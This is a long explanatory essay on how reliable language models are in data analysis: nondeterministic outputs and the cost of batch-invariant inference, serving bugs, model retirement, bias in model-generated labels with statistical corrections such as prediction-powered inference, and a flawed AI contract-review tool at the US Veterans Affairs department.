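Models can usually compute the reading they leave out, so a system can return more of the possible readings without a stronger model. Xu and colleagues first ask a model whether a request is ambiguous, then have it answer each reading in a separate call and show both results if they differ. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of ambiguous requests that got an answer for every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points. In simulated conversations, it also needed fewer replies from the user than asking a clarifying question first.

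The same sets of requests could show how much verifiers can catch. A verifier would check the query that averages the daily prices against each request in turn. It should accept the query for the request that asks for that calculation and reject it for the one that asks for the other. It should also accept the query for the open request, but report the choice of calculation. Verifiers that fail on the two specific requests are missing errors that are plain from the wording, and better checking could fix that. If they pass, most of the remaining errors depend on a choice that only the manager can make.

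How many wrong queries go uncaught in practice depends on how people ask questions at work, which benchmarks can't show. A company could find out by collecting a few hundred real questions, showing the people who asked them both answers when a question can be read two ways, and recording how often the tool had given the answer they didn't mean.

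## Whether the same question gives the same answer twice

Suppose the manager asks for March sales on Monday and again on Friday, and the data hasn't changed. On Monday the model writes the query that leaves out most of 31 March, and she gets $9,000. On Friday it writes one that covers the whole day, and she gets $9,300. She can tell from the difference that at least one figure is wrong. If the model had made the same mistake both times, the figures would have matched and she would have had no warning.

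People who want repeatable answers may need identical text or only an equivalent result, such as the same total from two differently written queries. Neither guarantees a correct result. PyDough's differently written queries all returned the right answers in its test, but a saved copy of Monday's query will return the wrong answer, $9,000, for as long as the shop keeps it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case, a system that is perfectly repeatable because it gives the same meaningless reply to every request.

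The manager needs equivalent results each time she asks the same question, and models don't always provide them. In a dbt Labs test, GPT-5.3 Codex wrote SQL for eight questions, 20 times each, and was right in 82 of the 160 runs. Since 82 is not a multiple of 20, at least one question got both right and wrong answers. Requiring identical output is stricter than she needs, but engineers aim for it because a computer can check it.

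### Why a model varies when it always takes the likeliest word

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token that could come next. The software usually picks among the high-scoring ones with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same question often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score.

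The scores come from adding up long lists of numbers, and computers round as they add. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,230, 2, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1,232 and rounds to 1,230, then gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and the last 4 is lost the same way, leaving 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,230 and 8, which add up to 1,238 and round to 1,240.

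The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, on a graphics chip whose units work in parallel. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that when the batch is small, the chip splits each sum between units that would otherwise be idle and then combines the parts. When the batch is large, each unit adds up whole sums by itself. The manager's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the model at that moment.

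The same question can get different answers because the result can depend on the batch of requests it is processed in, which a customer can't see or control. The calculation is repeatable for any given batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues against the common explanation that answers vary because parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. In its test, multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time.

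The differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. The lab's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but each later token depends on the ones before it, so the answers went on to differ in other ways. When the researchers fixed the order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

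In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but once they differed, they rarely matched again.

Short outputs should vary less often than long ones, because a model has only one chance to change its answer when it labels a review "True" or "False", but hundreds when it writes a long SQL query. A filter runs on every row, though, and some rows will be borderline, so some answers may still change between runs. In a cascade, a tiny change in a review's score can also move the score across a threshold and change which model judges the review.

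Zhao and colleagues cite a study that ran hosted models repeatedly at settings meant to remove randomness and found a gap of as much as 70% between the best and worst accuracy possible on a task across those runs.

### What it costs to fix the order of addition

The fix that Thinking Machines Lab used is called batch-invariant computation. It makes the chip split every sum in the same way whatever the batch size, which gives up some of the speed that comes from adapting to the load. Two popular open-source programs for running models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer it as an option. Published figures for the slowdown differ widely, partly because some give the extra time and others the lost output per second. Here they are all converted to extra time:

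| Test | Models and workload | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, on vLLM | Qwen-3-8B, 1,000 short answers | 61.5% |
| SGLang's own test | Qwen3-8B, 256 requests at a time, up to 8,192 tokens each | 34.35% on average |
| Gond and colleagues, on SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 requests | 32% to 56% |
| Zhao and colleagues, on vLLM | three much larger models | up to about 285% |

The 61.5% slowdown comes from a run that took 42 seconds instead of 26, using code the lab had done little to speed up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports the 34.35% average slowdown and compares the two figures as evidence of progress. But the workloads were different, and the average leaves out the slowest of three versions of the software, which took 45% to 55% longer. In 50 trials of each test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs,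 while its repeatable mode produced one. LMSYS still recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hopes to bring the slowdown below 20%.

A request for repeatable output can also slow down the other requests in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Their system generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in blocks of a fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system keeps everything before it, takes the recalculated token and continues from there. Only requests that ask for repeatability go through this check, and in the same test output fell only to 911 tokens a second. Even when every request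 needed repeatable output, the system had to redo at most 11% of the tokens.

Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant. Their system reads each prompt separately, then writes all the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. Its output per second was 15% to 324% higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. This suits a job that labels 10,000 reviews overnight, which would keep the places full, but it is a poor fit for the manager's single question because the chip would do the work of 256 requests to answer one.

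It's less certain that the repeatable modes always work. Qin and colleagues compared scores bit by bit while varying the batch size, splitting long prompts and reusing stored work from earlier requests. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's repeatable mode matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, every repeatable version of vLLM and SGLang that they tried had mismatches in every category. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a word, but a company can't rely on a test run on a different model.

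Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used proof-checking software to verify that its outputs would match, given some assumptions about the chip and its compiler. Vosti runs on a single chip, so it doesn't yet cover the largest models. It is also slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

### A repeatable server can repeat a bug

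Fixing the order of addition doesn't help if the serving software runs the model incorrectly. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected 90 silent errors from the bug reports of vLLM (48) and SGLang (42), all cases where the answers had become worse or inconsistent. The researchers found these errors by keyword search, so 90 isn't an error rate, and the sample includes only errors that users noticed and reported.

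One of these errors affected Gemma 3 on vLLM. Its score on a common-sense test fell by nearly 30%, and the developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. vLLM had limited how much of the earlier text every layer could use. In one example, a customer orders food for $15, $3 and $2, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. On a trusted reference program, the model answered $29. On vLLM, it listed the same three prices, added 15 + 15 + 15, and gave a total of $100.

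Gu and colleagues analysed the 70 errors whose reports the developers had closed. About 44% showed up as lower accuracy in otherwise normal text. The causes were spread across the general serving code (30.6%), the code for particular models (25.5%), the low-level code for the chips (24.5%) and rounding (19.4%). The repeatable modes address only rounding, and even there they would make some errors consistent without removing them.

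For a company with its own server, this means a routine software update can change its figures even if the model, the question and the data stay the same. Gu and colleagues' tool, EKKA, runs the same prompt through the suspect software and a reference program and compares the intermediate results. On 17 real errors, the faulty component was among its top three candidates in 80% of first attempts, at an average cost of about $30 per diagnosis. It also located four errors that were still open, and the developers confirmed them. But somebody has to suspect an error before using the tool. A company can look for such errors by keeping a few hundred questions with checked answers and rerunning them after every update.

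### What model providers promise

Most companies rent their models and can't choose how the server adds numbers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) described a partial remedy. A customer could send a number called a seed, which fixes the random choices, and get back a "fingerprint" that identified the current model and server set-up. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all matched, the outputs would "mostly be identical". In the guide's example, five requests with the same seed at temperature 0 returned the same fingerprint but four different texts.

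OpenAI has archived the guide. A user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, says that the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces still accepts a seed but marks it as deprecated, and that the newer one has no seed setting. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, tells customers that repeatable output isn't guaranteed and that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

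Other providers offer little more assurance that answers will repeat. Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for one of its code libraries, notes that results aren't fully deterministic even at temperature 0. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has a temperature setting, and any value a customer sends has no effect. Cohere goes further, saying that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that model updates may invalidate the seed.

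### Models that change or disappear

Updates are a bigger problem than rounding for anyone checking an old figure, because the model that produced it may be gone. OpenAI lets customers request `chat-latest`, a name that always points to a recent model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company switched that name to a new model on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it regularly. A customer using the name may get a different model in December than in early November without changing its own code.

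A customer can avoid this by naming a dated version, but only until that version is retired. OpenAI plans to shut down `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. The company does give notice, and its list of retirements, *Deprecations*, shows that it warned users of older image models six months before removing them.

Replacing a model with its successor can cause both visible errors and silent changes. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes examples of both. The new model returns an error if a request turns off its step-by-step thinking, so an engineer would notice at once. But if a request doesn't specify an effort level, Opus 5.5 uses medium effort, whereas Claude Opus 5 used high. The request still succeeds, but the answer may differ.

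A company that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely. To be sure of repeating an old result exactly, it would also have to keep the serving software and the same type of chip, because Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover other hardware, software versions or number formats.

### Excel's COPILOT function

Microsoft's COPILOT function brought these problems into ordinary spreadsheets by putting a model's answer straight into a cell. For example, `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)` labelled 99 pieces of feedback. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* reports that the company announced the function in August 2025 and planned a full launch for January 2027.

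During testing, Microsoft told users to use ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility" and to avoid the function for financial reporting and legal documents. It also warned that the model behind the function would change, so the same inputs might later give different results. Users could keep a result fixed by copying the cell and pasting it back as a plain value.

The function never fully launched. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* says the function stopped being available on 14 September 2026. Existing workbooks keep the results Excel had already calculated as stored values, but a cell shows the error `#NAME?` if Excel recalculates it.

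Suppose the manager had used the function to label 100 reviews and an ordinary `COUNTIF` formula to count the complaints. The labels and the count still look fine in December. Then she corrects a typo in one review, Excel recalculates its label, and the cell shows an error. `COUNTIF` skips that cell, so if the review was a complaint, the count falls by one without showing an error.

Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available*, says that removing the function streamlines Copilot in Excel, so the removal shouldn't be taken as an admission that the function was unreliable. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* says the explanation lacks detail. Users can still request the same kinds of task in a side panel.

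### What to store

The old cells in those workbooks still hold the prompt and the answer, but not the name of the model that gave it. Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to do later. Deriving the same figure again takes much less than making the model repeat its judgement:

| | The model wrote a query | The model judged each row |
|---|---|---|
| To derive the figure again | the query, a snapshot of the tables, the database engine's version and settings | the label for every row, a snapshot of the rows, the formula that counts them |
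| To ask the model again | the question, the table descriptions, the model's dated version and settings | the prompt, the model's dated version and settings, and any cascade thresholds |
| On a company's own server | also the model file, the serving software's version and the type of chip | the same |
| When new data arrive | run the query again, without a model | ask a model about the new rows |
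| When someone finds a mistake | correct the query and run it again | correct the labels, or ask again about every row |

For a data agent, the company would store each operation and its result, as RADAR does.

Both kinds of record need little storage. A query is a few lines long, and 10,000 labels take up less space than a photograph. For a figure the shop has already reported, storing the model's output gives most of the benefit of a repeatable model without slowing anything down.

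A stored query also works for next month's figure, whereas stored labels cover only the reviews the model has already read. If the provider has replaced the model by then, the shop may compare March's complaints as judged by one model with April's as judged by another. If the old model finds 100 complaints in March and the new one finds 120 in April, the rise might come entirely from the change of model. To find out, the shop can have the new model read March's reviews as well. If it also finds 120 complaints in March, complaints didn't rise in April.

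Some organisations have to keep such records. Since 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, has expected the largest banks to document and explain how they combine their risk data, whether automatically or by someone's judgement. A bank could explain a stored query line by line. If a model had sorted the loans into risk classes, the bank could show the prompt, the model's version and each label, but there would be no rule behind the labels for it to show.

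Gond and colleagues count audits among the tasks that need exactly repeatable output. A rerun that reproduces the stored labels would confirm that nobody had edited them. An access log could provide much of that assurance with less effort, so the case for a repeatable model is stronger in testing. If the output never varies by chance, an engineer who changes a prompt or updates the software can attribute any difference to that change.

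### What would settle the question of cost

The studies of repeatable models measure tokens and seconds, but a company needs to know how much its own figures vary. It could run its complaint filter 20 times on the same 10,000 reviews, at different times of day, and record the count for each product. Few managers would pay to remove the variation if the total stayed between 898 and 902, but they might if one product moved from fourth to first on the list of complaints.

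The company could then run the same job in a repeatable mode and compare the bills. If fees rose in line with the extra time in SGLang's and Thinking Machines Lab's tests, the ACTIS cascade's bill for 10,000 reviews would rise from $1.60 to between $2.15 and $2.60, which hardly matters for a monthly report. For a provider that runs models for millions of people, a third more computing time for every request would be very expensive, so a system like Gond and colleagues', which adds the extra time only to the requests that need it, would matter more.

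The test should use the large models that companies rent, which run across many chips. Vosti doesn't support such models yet, and Zhao and colleagues tested only answers of up to eight tokens. The test should also include a software update, because a mode that repeats its answers only until the next update is of limited use to an auditor.

Measuring how consistently a model answers doesn't help a company reproduce a figure if the model is no longer available. A company that rents its model would need the provider to keep a dated version running for as long as the company must be able to defend its figures, usually several years for accounts. It is unknown what providers would charge for this, and storing the outputs would be cheaper for many figures.

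## What later calculations inherit from model errors

Storing a model's labels makes a figure repeatable, but a repeatable figure can still be several times too high. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 reviews (2%) describe a dangerous fault, such as a kettle that gives electric shocks. A model reads every review, detects 95% of the dangerous faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other reviews. It is right 95% of the time, so the manager might expect its few mistakes to cancel out. But it flags 190 of the 200 real cases and 490 of the 9,800 others, which makes 680 reviews, or 6.8%. In general,

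reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

and here 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068, more than three times the true share.

The model misses 10 cases and adds 490 because far more reviews describe no dangerous fault than describe one. The two kinds of mistake would cancel only if half the reviews described a dangerous fault. More data makes the estimate look more trustworthy without correcting it. The usual 95% interval for sampling error runs from 6.3% to 7.3% with 10,000 reviews and from 6.75% to 6.85% with a million, and both exclude the true 2%.

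The reported count equals the true count × recall / precision, and precision here is only 190 / 680, or 28%.

### When errors follow the kind of record

If a model's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in every group, differences between groups shrink but keep their direction. For example, if 10% of kettle reviews and 4% of toaster reviews describe a fault, a model that detects 95% of those reviews and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 14% and 8.6%. The 6-point gap becomes 5.4 points because it is multiplied by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.9 here.

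Real models tend to err more on some kinds of record than on others. Suppose the shop also gets emails, and the model wrongly flags 12% of those that don't describe a fault because people write more bluntly in emails. If 2% of both emails and reviews describe a fault, the model reports 13.7% for emails and 6.8% for reviews, which creates a false difference. If the true shares are 2% of emails and 9.6% of reviews, the model reports just under 14% for both, which hides a nearly fivefold difference.

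Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found an error of this kind in current models. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 1.25 million news comments as toxic or not, and they compared its labels with the majority vote of each comment's human raters. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. The corresponding rates for a single human rater, compared with the others, were 6% and 10%.

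Words that address someone, such as "you", become more common as an online exchange goes on. They appear in 23% of harmless opening comments and 61% of harmless comments six or more replies deep. Haiku tends to mistake direct address for toxicity, so its labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas the human labels show a fall of 0.12. A researcher using Haiku would conclude that online discussions escalate. Changing "you" to "they" throughout a sample removed two-thirds of the false rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false rise larger, as did letting it think for longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 distorted the trend even more than Haiku.

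A similar problem affects the commercial system described in *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026). The system estimates how many of a customer's records meet a condition written in ordinary language. A fast classifier scores up to 1,000 sampled records, and a table converts each score into the probability that a slower, more expensive model would accept the record. Over 1.66 million test cases, these probabilities differed from the expensive model's verdicts by about 0.4 percentage points on average. Yet the estimated counts were about 15% too high overall, because errors within a single condition don't cancel out the way they do across many conditions.

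The choice of model introduces an error that every record shares. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety benchmark in which three models judged 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Judging more responses with the same model wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of judge. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors, which leave out this uncertainty, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

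### The same hypotheses with human and model labels

Social scientists face this problem whenever they have a model label texts and then run statistics on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

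The study took 21 datasets that already had human labels and drew from them 37 labelling tasks, such as detecting humour or classifying sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models, all now old, ranged from small open ones with a billion parameters to GPT-4o.

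The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One might ask whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they fitted

logit(P(label = 1)) = a + b × group

where the group is 0 for Labour and 1 for Conservative, and b measures the difference between them. They fitted it once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, about 1.4 million regressions in all, and checked whether both gave the same answer at the usual 5% significance level.

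| Labels from | False findings | Missed effects | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice of label | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

False findings are given as a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and missed effects and wrong directions as shares of the hypotheses for which the labels did show one. The overall risk is the average of the two groups' error rates, so it equals half the sum of the first three columns.

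GPT-4o, the best model, led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. Missed effects were the most common error for nearly every model, occurring in 31.7% to 59.1% of cases. This is consistent with the fact that labeling errors shrink a difference when they are unrelated to the groups being compared. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the size under human labels only 2.7% of the time.

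The risk varied widely by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of an issue, depending on the model. More accurate labels lowered the risk on average, but one task with an F1 score of 0.93 still had a 50% risk. Few-shot examples and more detailed prompts made almost no difference. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

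Baumann and colleagues also found no link between the risk and how well human labellers agreed with each other. They had removed the texts on which the labellers disagreed, which weakens this evidence because many tasks then had a perfect agreement score and scores varied little between tasks. The result does show that a high agreement score after such filtering is no reason to trust a model with the task.

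By choosing among models and prompts, a researcher could usually get the result they wanted. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Using only the seven best models reduced the 94.4% figure to 69.7%.

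### Objections and newer models

In *Language Model Hacking*, Card finds Baumann and colleagues' results broadly convincing but questions several of their choices. They treat the human labels as the truth, although a strong model may be more reliable than students or crowd workers. They also generated about half the hypotheses automatically, often by splitting the texts by whether they contained a certain word. Few researchers would test such hypotheses, and the word itself could sway the model's labels.

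This last objection is a fair criticism of the headline percentages, but the "you" result shows that the problem also occurs outside artificial comparisons. Groups that a business wants to compare, such as emails and reviews, often differ in wording too.

Card suggests splitting the texts at random as a cleaner test. The true difference is then zero on average, so any significant results beyond the expected 5% are due to the model's errors. Baumann and colleagues included such a split but made little use of it.

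Newer models haven't removed the risk. Yue and Vance drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and asked whether toxicity rose, fell or did neither as replies got deeper. Haiku's labels gave a different answer from the human labels in 70% to 100% of the samples, with the most disagreement in the largest ones. The test covered one kind of label on one kind of text, so it doesn't show how current models would do on the other tasks.

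Other 2026 results are more encouraging for models that suit the task. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), the estimated effect of how news articles portray Donald Trump was 0.043 with human labels, 0.045 with labels from GPT-4o mini after further training, and 0.106 with labels from Llama-3.3-70B, about 2.5 times the human-label estimate. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested open models that prepared survey data for analysis. Data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right coefficient in all six regressions. A recoding mistake by the worst model changed a difference in the income analysis from −£38.64 to +£10.60.

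### Undoing the error with known error rates

If the manager knows the detection and false-alarm rates, she can turn the formula around, as Zhou and colleagues did for BIRD's labels:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the dangerous faults, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives a corrected rate of (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade other models' answers.

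The estimator is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when the true share is small. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.8% would imply a true share of 3.1%, and if it were 6%, a true share of 0.9%. The estimator also needs the right error rates for each group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two things being compared can itself create a difference between their estimates.

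The standard correction for a trend divides it by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the toxicity study, this difference is about 0.46 for Haiku, so the correction increases the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The correction assumes that errors only shrank the trend, but here they created it.

### Correcting a total with 500 human labels

A safer method compares the model with people on a random sample and doesn't assume anything about how the model errs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave the method its name, and it builds on older techniques from survey sampling. The shop could use it like this:

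1. The model labels all 10,000 reviews and flags 6.8%.
2. Staff draw 500 reviews at random, read them without seeing the model's labels, and find 12 dangerous faults, or 2.4%.
3. They count how many of the same 500 the model had flagged. The answer is 38, or 7.6%.
4. In the sample, the model's share was 5.2 points too high, so they subtract 5.2 from 6.8 and get 1.6%.

As a formula,

corrected share = model's share of all reviews + (human share of sample − model's share of sample)

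Over many random samples, the corrected figure averages out to the true value, however bad the model is. But any one sample can be off, and here the corrected figure is less precise than the staff's own 2.4%. The model raises so many false alarms that the number falling in a random sample varies a lot, which makes the corrected figure vary too.

A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the model a weight λ:

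corrected share = human share of sample + λ × (model's share of all reviews − model's share of sample)

If λ is 0, this ignores the model, and if λ is 1, it gives the earlier formula. The method estimates λ from the sample, giving the model more weight the better its labels track the human ones. For the dangerous faults, the best value is about 0.28:

| Method | Estimate (true share 2%) | 95% margin |
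|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 6.8% | ±0.5 points, but 4.8 points too high |
| 500 human labels alone | 2.4% | ±1.2 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 1.6% | ±1.9 points |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.28) | 2.2% | ±1.1 points |

Adding the model's labels for 10,000 reviews narrowed the margin by about a tenth of a point. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that explains why. The number of human labels needed falls by roughly R², the share of the variation in human labels that the model explains. Here R² is about 25%, so 375 human labels plus the model give about the same precision as 500 without it. If half the reviews described a fault, the same model would have an R² of 81%, and 95 human labels would be enough to match 500. The method therefore reduces labeling most for common categories, while managers often care about rare ones. Keeping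 the model's probability for each review, instead of only its yes or no, can reduce labeling further, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

### Correcting labels that go into a regression

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions, such as whether dangerous faults are more common in reviews of older kettles. It replaces each label with

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of choosing this review for reading

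for the reviews that people read, and keeps the model's label for the rest. The shop reads 500 of 10,000 reviews, so the probability is 0.05. If the model flagged a review and a person finds nothing dangerous in it, its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. Of every 20 false alarms, staff will read about one. Its −19 cancels the 19 that nobody read, and an ordinary regression on the corrected labels then gives an unbiased result. (The full method first adjusts the model's labels with a second model, which makes the estimate more precise.)

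A label of −19 has no meaning for that one review. The method corrects totals, averages and trends, but it can't identify which of the 680 flagged reviews are false alarms. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports little bias and roughly accurate error margins on 18 social science tasks.

### When the correction fails or gains little

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. They had people label texts chosen at random, texts on which the model was least confident, or texts chosen by a program that predicts the model's errors. They then analysed the human labels alone or combined them with the model's labels, with or without a statistical correction. For each option that used model labels, they picked the model in three ways.

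Mixing human and model labels without correction gave false findings in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. The best correction lowered the false-finding rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected mixing did. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

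Card finds this surprising, since in theory a corrected estimate should do at least as well as the human labels it uses. Card also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which design-based supervised learning became worthwhile only with about 800 to 1,000 human labels.

Part of the explanation is that the theory describes large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses small ones, where the model's quality must be estimated from the same few labels that the method is meant to improve on. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between model and human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.1 with 102. Many models exceed it easily, so small samples can't be the full explanation. In several of Baumann and colleagues' tasks the models labelled poorly,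 and a weakly correlated model adds little even when it does no harm.

The correction can also fail outright:

- People may choose the sample by hand, or pick reviews that look interesting, so that nobody knows each review's probability of selection.
- The human labels may be wrong, in which case the method faithfully corrects towards the wrong answer.
- Someone may have trained the model on the same records. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), its errors then look too small and the margins come out too narrow.
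- A random sample may contain almost none of the records that matter most. In tests by Yue and Vance, the 95% margins from PPI++ contained the true value as little as 55% of the time in the worst case.

To address the last problem, Yue and Vance have people label the comments that most affect the trend and whose labels are hardest to predict, then weight each comment by its known chance of selection. With 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, their margins were about three-quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

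*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that uses three or more imperfect labellers and no human labels, and notes that labels can bias later results even when they are over 90% accurate. The method would have to handle mistakes that the labellers share. For example, all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged "you" too often.

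### A figure without its error rate

Suppose the manager writes "6.8% of reviews report a dangerous fault" in a report, without giving the detection and false-alarm rates. A colleague who allows $40 to investigate each case then budgets $27,200 instead of $8,000. The next year the true rate doubles to 4%, the model flags 8.6% of reviews, and a second report describes a rise of about a quarter.

Anyone who had the two rates could correct both mistakes. Someone who had only the 6.8% figure and the model's 95% detection rate could conclude only that the true share is between zero and about 7%. Model labels and exact values look the same in a spreadsheet, so the person who creates the labels is usually the last one who could attach a warning.

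Software can automatically attach a range to each estimate. SignalCount returns each count with a 90% interval. For customers whose data wasn't used to set the interval, it contained the expensive model's count 92% of the time. Pinterest has a comparable system for measuring what share of the content people see falls into certain categories. Xu, O'Sullivan and Paek (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, report that its 95% intervals contained a language model's figure in 92% of about 300 audits. Neither system's intervals account for errors in the model they are checked against, and a cascade's guarantee has the same limit.

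### When model labels are safe to build on

A labeller's overall accuracy doesn't show how wrong a later calculation will be, because that depends on where the errors fall. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller whose agreement with people is 0.9, where 1 is perfect, could still produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. A company should therefore decide which figure it needs, have people label a random sample within each group that the figure compares, and calculate the figure from both the human labels and the model's. To compare complaint rates in emails and reviews, for example, it needs a sample of each.

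The most useful study would repeat Baumann and colleagues' tasks with current models and report real research questions separately from automatically generated ones. Randomly splitting the texts would give the false-finding rate without treating human labels as the truth. The study would also need a human benchmark, since two careful teams can label the same texts and reach different conclusions. In the toxicity study, one rater's labels gave a different answer from the majority of the other raters in 15% to 37% of samples, depending on sample size. If a model's labels changed the answer no more often than that, the case for paying people to label everything would be weak.

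## What has gone wrong in real use

The best-documented case of a model supplying wrong figures to a large organisation involves a tool that reviewed contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, and it buys services such as blood analysis and internet access from private companies. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and this department had about 76,000.

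Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, took on the job for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then led. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help with the code. ProPublica (2025), a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all called the script flawed.

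### 1,100 contracts at $34 million each

For each contract, the program sent a model only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract number and the total value. In a second pass over the same text, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. OpenAI had models that could read over 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the department was already paying for.

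The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, this happened because the program sometimes supplied an outdated version of a contract that listed a much larger amount, and the model sometimes picked an unrelated number from the page.

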